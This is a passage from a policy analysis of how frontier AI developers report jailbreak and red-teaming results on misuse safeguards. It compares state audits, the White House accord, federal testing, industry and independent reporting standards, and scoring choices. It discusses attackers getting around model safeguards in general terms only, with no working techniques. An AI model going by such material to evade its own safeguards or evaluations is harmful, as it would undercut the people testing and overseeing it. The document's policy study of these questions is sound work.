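- they must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety;
- neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings;
- they get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents;
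- they report whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations, the state of its internal controls, and how they conducted the audit.

The company can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect details of working jailbreaks, but they make it harder for an auditor to document a disagreement with the company. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

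The audit does not test whether the safeguards are adequate. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls it "relatively modest" for this reason and argues that it can achieve its purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks. Developer A could pass by running the scripts it promised, and Developer B by hiring the experts it promised. A company that promised very little could also pass, so the audit may give companies another reason to write vague frameworks.

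SB 315 standardises one aspect of the format. Unlike SB 53, it requires large developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then collect every company's results automatically. But because the act doesn't define the fields, software could read A's 0.4% and B's 600 hours and still be unable to rank them.

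Unlike New York's office, Illinois's emergency management agency, which administers the act, has no general power to add reporting requirements. But large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the agency from January 2027, and it could try to use this form to ask for safeguard results, as New York's office could with its registration statement.

### The White House accord and federal testing

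SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed on dates for it in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has committed to do.

By 31 December 2026, it will:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

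By 31 January 2027, it will:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord could reach companies that other rules don't. Meta, for example, declined to sign the EU code but has agreed to hire an auditor under the accord. The accord also moves a year faster than Illinois. However, the commitments are voluntary, and as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The listed commitments also don't specify what the auditors must examine or whether anyone outside the company will see their findings.

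Each company could write its own "minimum internal standards", so they would not necessarily provide a common benchmark. One company might require a filter to block 99% of a fixed set of prompts, and another might require a week of expert red-teaming. The administration's task force could still encourage the companies to align their standards. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*), so its report is due around the end of January.

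The federal government may already have something closer to a shared test. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, to stop publishing its assessments, according to Tech Policy Press. If the center runs the same tests on several companies' models, officials can compare the results, but customers and independent researchers can't.

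Secrecy causes practical problems. When Anthropic released Fable to the public, officials who feared that people could get around its safeguards raised their concerns through informal channels, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. A standard report on the safeguards would have given both sides the same figures to argue about, though it would not have settled whether the model was safe to release.

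### A federal law, and sharing between states

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one. It had not done so by early December 2026, and an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. If a federal law copied SB 53 and overrode the state laws, it would end Illinois's audits and New York's power to add requirements, and leave every developer free to choose its own format for reporting on safeguards.

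ARI, which opposes such a copy, wants a federal agency to have authority to start formal standard-setting and require companies to follow the resulting standards. The agency could also change which parts of a framework companies must report. ARI prefers an agency because Congress can take years to update a law even when there is general agreement. This would be the strongest American route to a common metric, because one body could both write a jailbreak test and require its use. But a single agency could also adopt a bad test for the whole country, or never adopt one.

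States could cooperate without waiting for Congress. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that they exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. This is more practical because New York's AI office is part of the state's financial regulator. But the states' confidential reports cover incidents and companies' internal use of models, so sharing them would rarely reveal how well the filters on customers' use performed. Sharing could still lead states to agree on common forms, which they might later extend to safeguard tests.

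### Reporting standards from outside government

The most developed reporting standard, *STREAM*, is for tests of capability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society about what a developer should disclose when it publishes an evaluation. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. It works as a checklist, so outsiders can apply it to a published report as easily as the developer can. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports that companies published in spring 2025, before the standard existed.

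STREAM standardises what a company explains, not which test it runs. A version for safeguards would also need items on the attackers.

A working group organised by NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has begun to define those items. It treats an evaluation result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. The system includes prompts, settings, tools and safeguards. The procedure includes the tasks, the evaluators' access and resources, the scoring, and the baseline for comparison. Changing any of these can change the result.

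GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, how they compare across models, or how they should strengthen as models become more capable. It makes seven recommendations. The UK AI Security Institute's template doesn't settle these questions, because it lets each developer choose the measurements.

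Industry has moved more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), which sorts safeguards by function. For example, it separates methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from methods that change how the model behaves. Shared terms are useful because two companies can't compare "filters" if they define the word differently. But the Forum declined to recommend a combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure their resilience. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also proposes tiers for reporting biological evaluations, including red-teaming.

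Independent testers have their own standard, AEF-1, which members of the AI Evaluator Forum wrote. SecureBio says it follows the standard by testing versions as close as possible to the ones customers will use and by also asking for versions without safety filters or safety training. If every outside evaluator did both, readers would routinely learn how much of a model's protection came from its filters.

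### How a voluntary standard could become binding

If the Frontier Model Forum published a standard report format for jailbreak tests and its members agreed to use it, the format would fit the EU code's definition of "best practice", which depends on what companies with frontier models accept. A signatory that left out the scoring rule would then have trouble persuading the AI Office that its report was adequate. The office could confirm this in guidance or request the missing information under Article 91.

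Under the code's "state of the art" duties, the shared test would be a minimum, and companies would have to add to it as methods improved.

In the United States, the standard would be introduced through developers' frameworks, where California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". A company could decline to use the Forum's report, but it would have to say so publicly, and in New York it would have to do so in detail. If it promised to use the report and then didn't, an attorney general could seek a penalty. In Illinois, an auditor would also check whether the company had kept its promise. Illinois audits must also follow "best practices", so a standard such as AEF-1 could influence how auditors work even if no developer adopted it.

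This route needs no new statute, and experts can update the standard without asking a legislature. But the regulated companies could agree on a report that makes all of them look good, or fail to agree at all. Companies would find it harder to influence a standard from independent researchers, but they could say it did not yet represent industry consensus. The AI Office has more freedom than the states because it can ask for information whether or not the industry has agreed on a format.

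### Should the law prescribe metrics?

The most practical reason to standardise, given in GovAI's October report, is that a regulator that can't compare companies' evaluations has difficulty telling whether safeguards are adequate or remain effective after release. The problem is greater for the public, since companies can choose what to publish. If a weak filter has a one-in-four chance of doing well on any test, a company that runs six independent tests and publishes only the best result has a 1 − 0.75^6, or about 82%, chance of having a good result to publish, compared with 25% if it runs one prescribed test. A common test would also be easier to verify, because an auditor or rival laboratory could repeat it without first reconstructing the company's method.

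Martino Lena makes the best argument on the other side. She thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so quickly, and notes that evaluations contain value judgements that better science won't settle. In its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have answered. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its scores. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 10, it scores 70% by OpenAI's rule and about 67% by SecureBio's. Both rules are defensible, and if a law prescribed one, the reported score would hide that choice.

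She proposes instead that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Each company would state what it chose and why, and the office could see which companies were consistent outliers. She wants this in the next revision of the code. It is a good proposal, and the list would be much easier to keep current than a test. But it would not let regulators compare companies' results, only their choices. A regulator could adopt the list and also require one shared test.

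The speed of change is a stronger objection to putting a metric in a statute than to putting one in guidance. The AI Office or New York's office could replace most of a test's prompts every year and keep some secret prompts unchanged so that readers could follow progress over time. A reporting rule also does not have to set a pass mark. The NYU center is right that benchmarks are contested, but that is a stronger reason not to ban a model for scoring 98% instead of 99% than it is to leave the score unpublished.

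Differences between safeguards are harder to accommodate. Fable 5 passes some risky questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them, so a refusal rate would misrepresent its safeguards. A better metric would be how often attackers get harmful help from the complete system. Even that would understate the effect of account monitoring, which may catch a misuser only after weeks of suspicious requests, long after most tests end. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't rely on filters at all. A prescribed test would therefore have to be narrow, covering, for example, only biological requests to models that run on the developer's own computers, and companies would need room to report what it misses.

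Disclosure can also help attackers, even though no serious proposal calls for publishing working jailbreaks. Attackers could use a table of comparable scores to choose which company's model to try first. This risk is real but probably small for models on public sale, because attackers can try several of them in an afternoon, and Timm and colleagues have already published such a comparison. For models that only vetted customers can use, a regulator could collect the scores and delay publication until the company had fixed the weaknesses.
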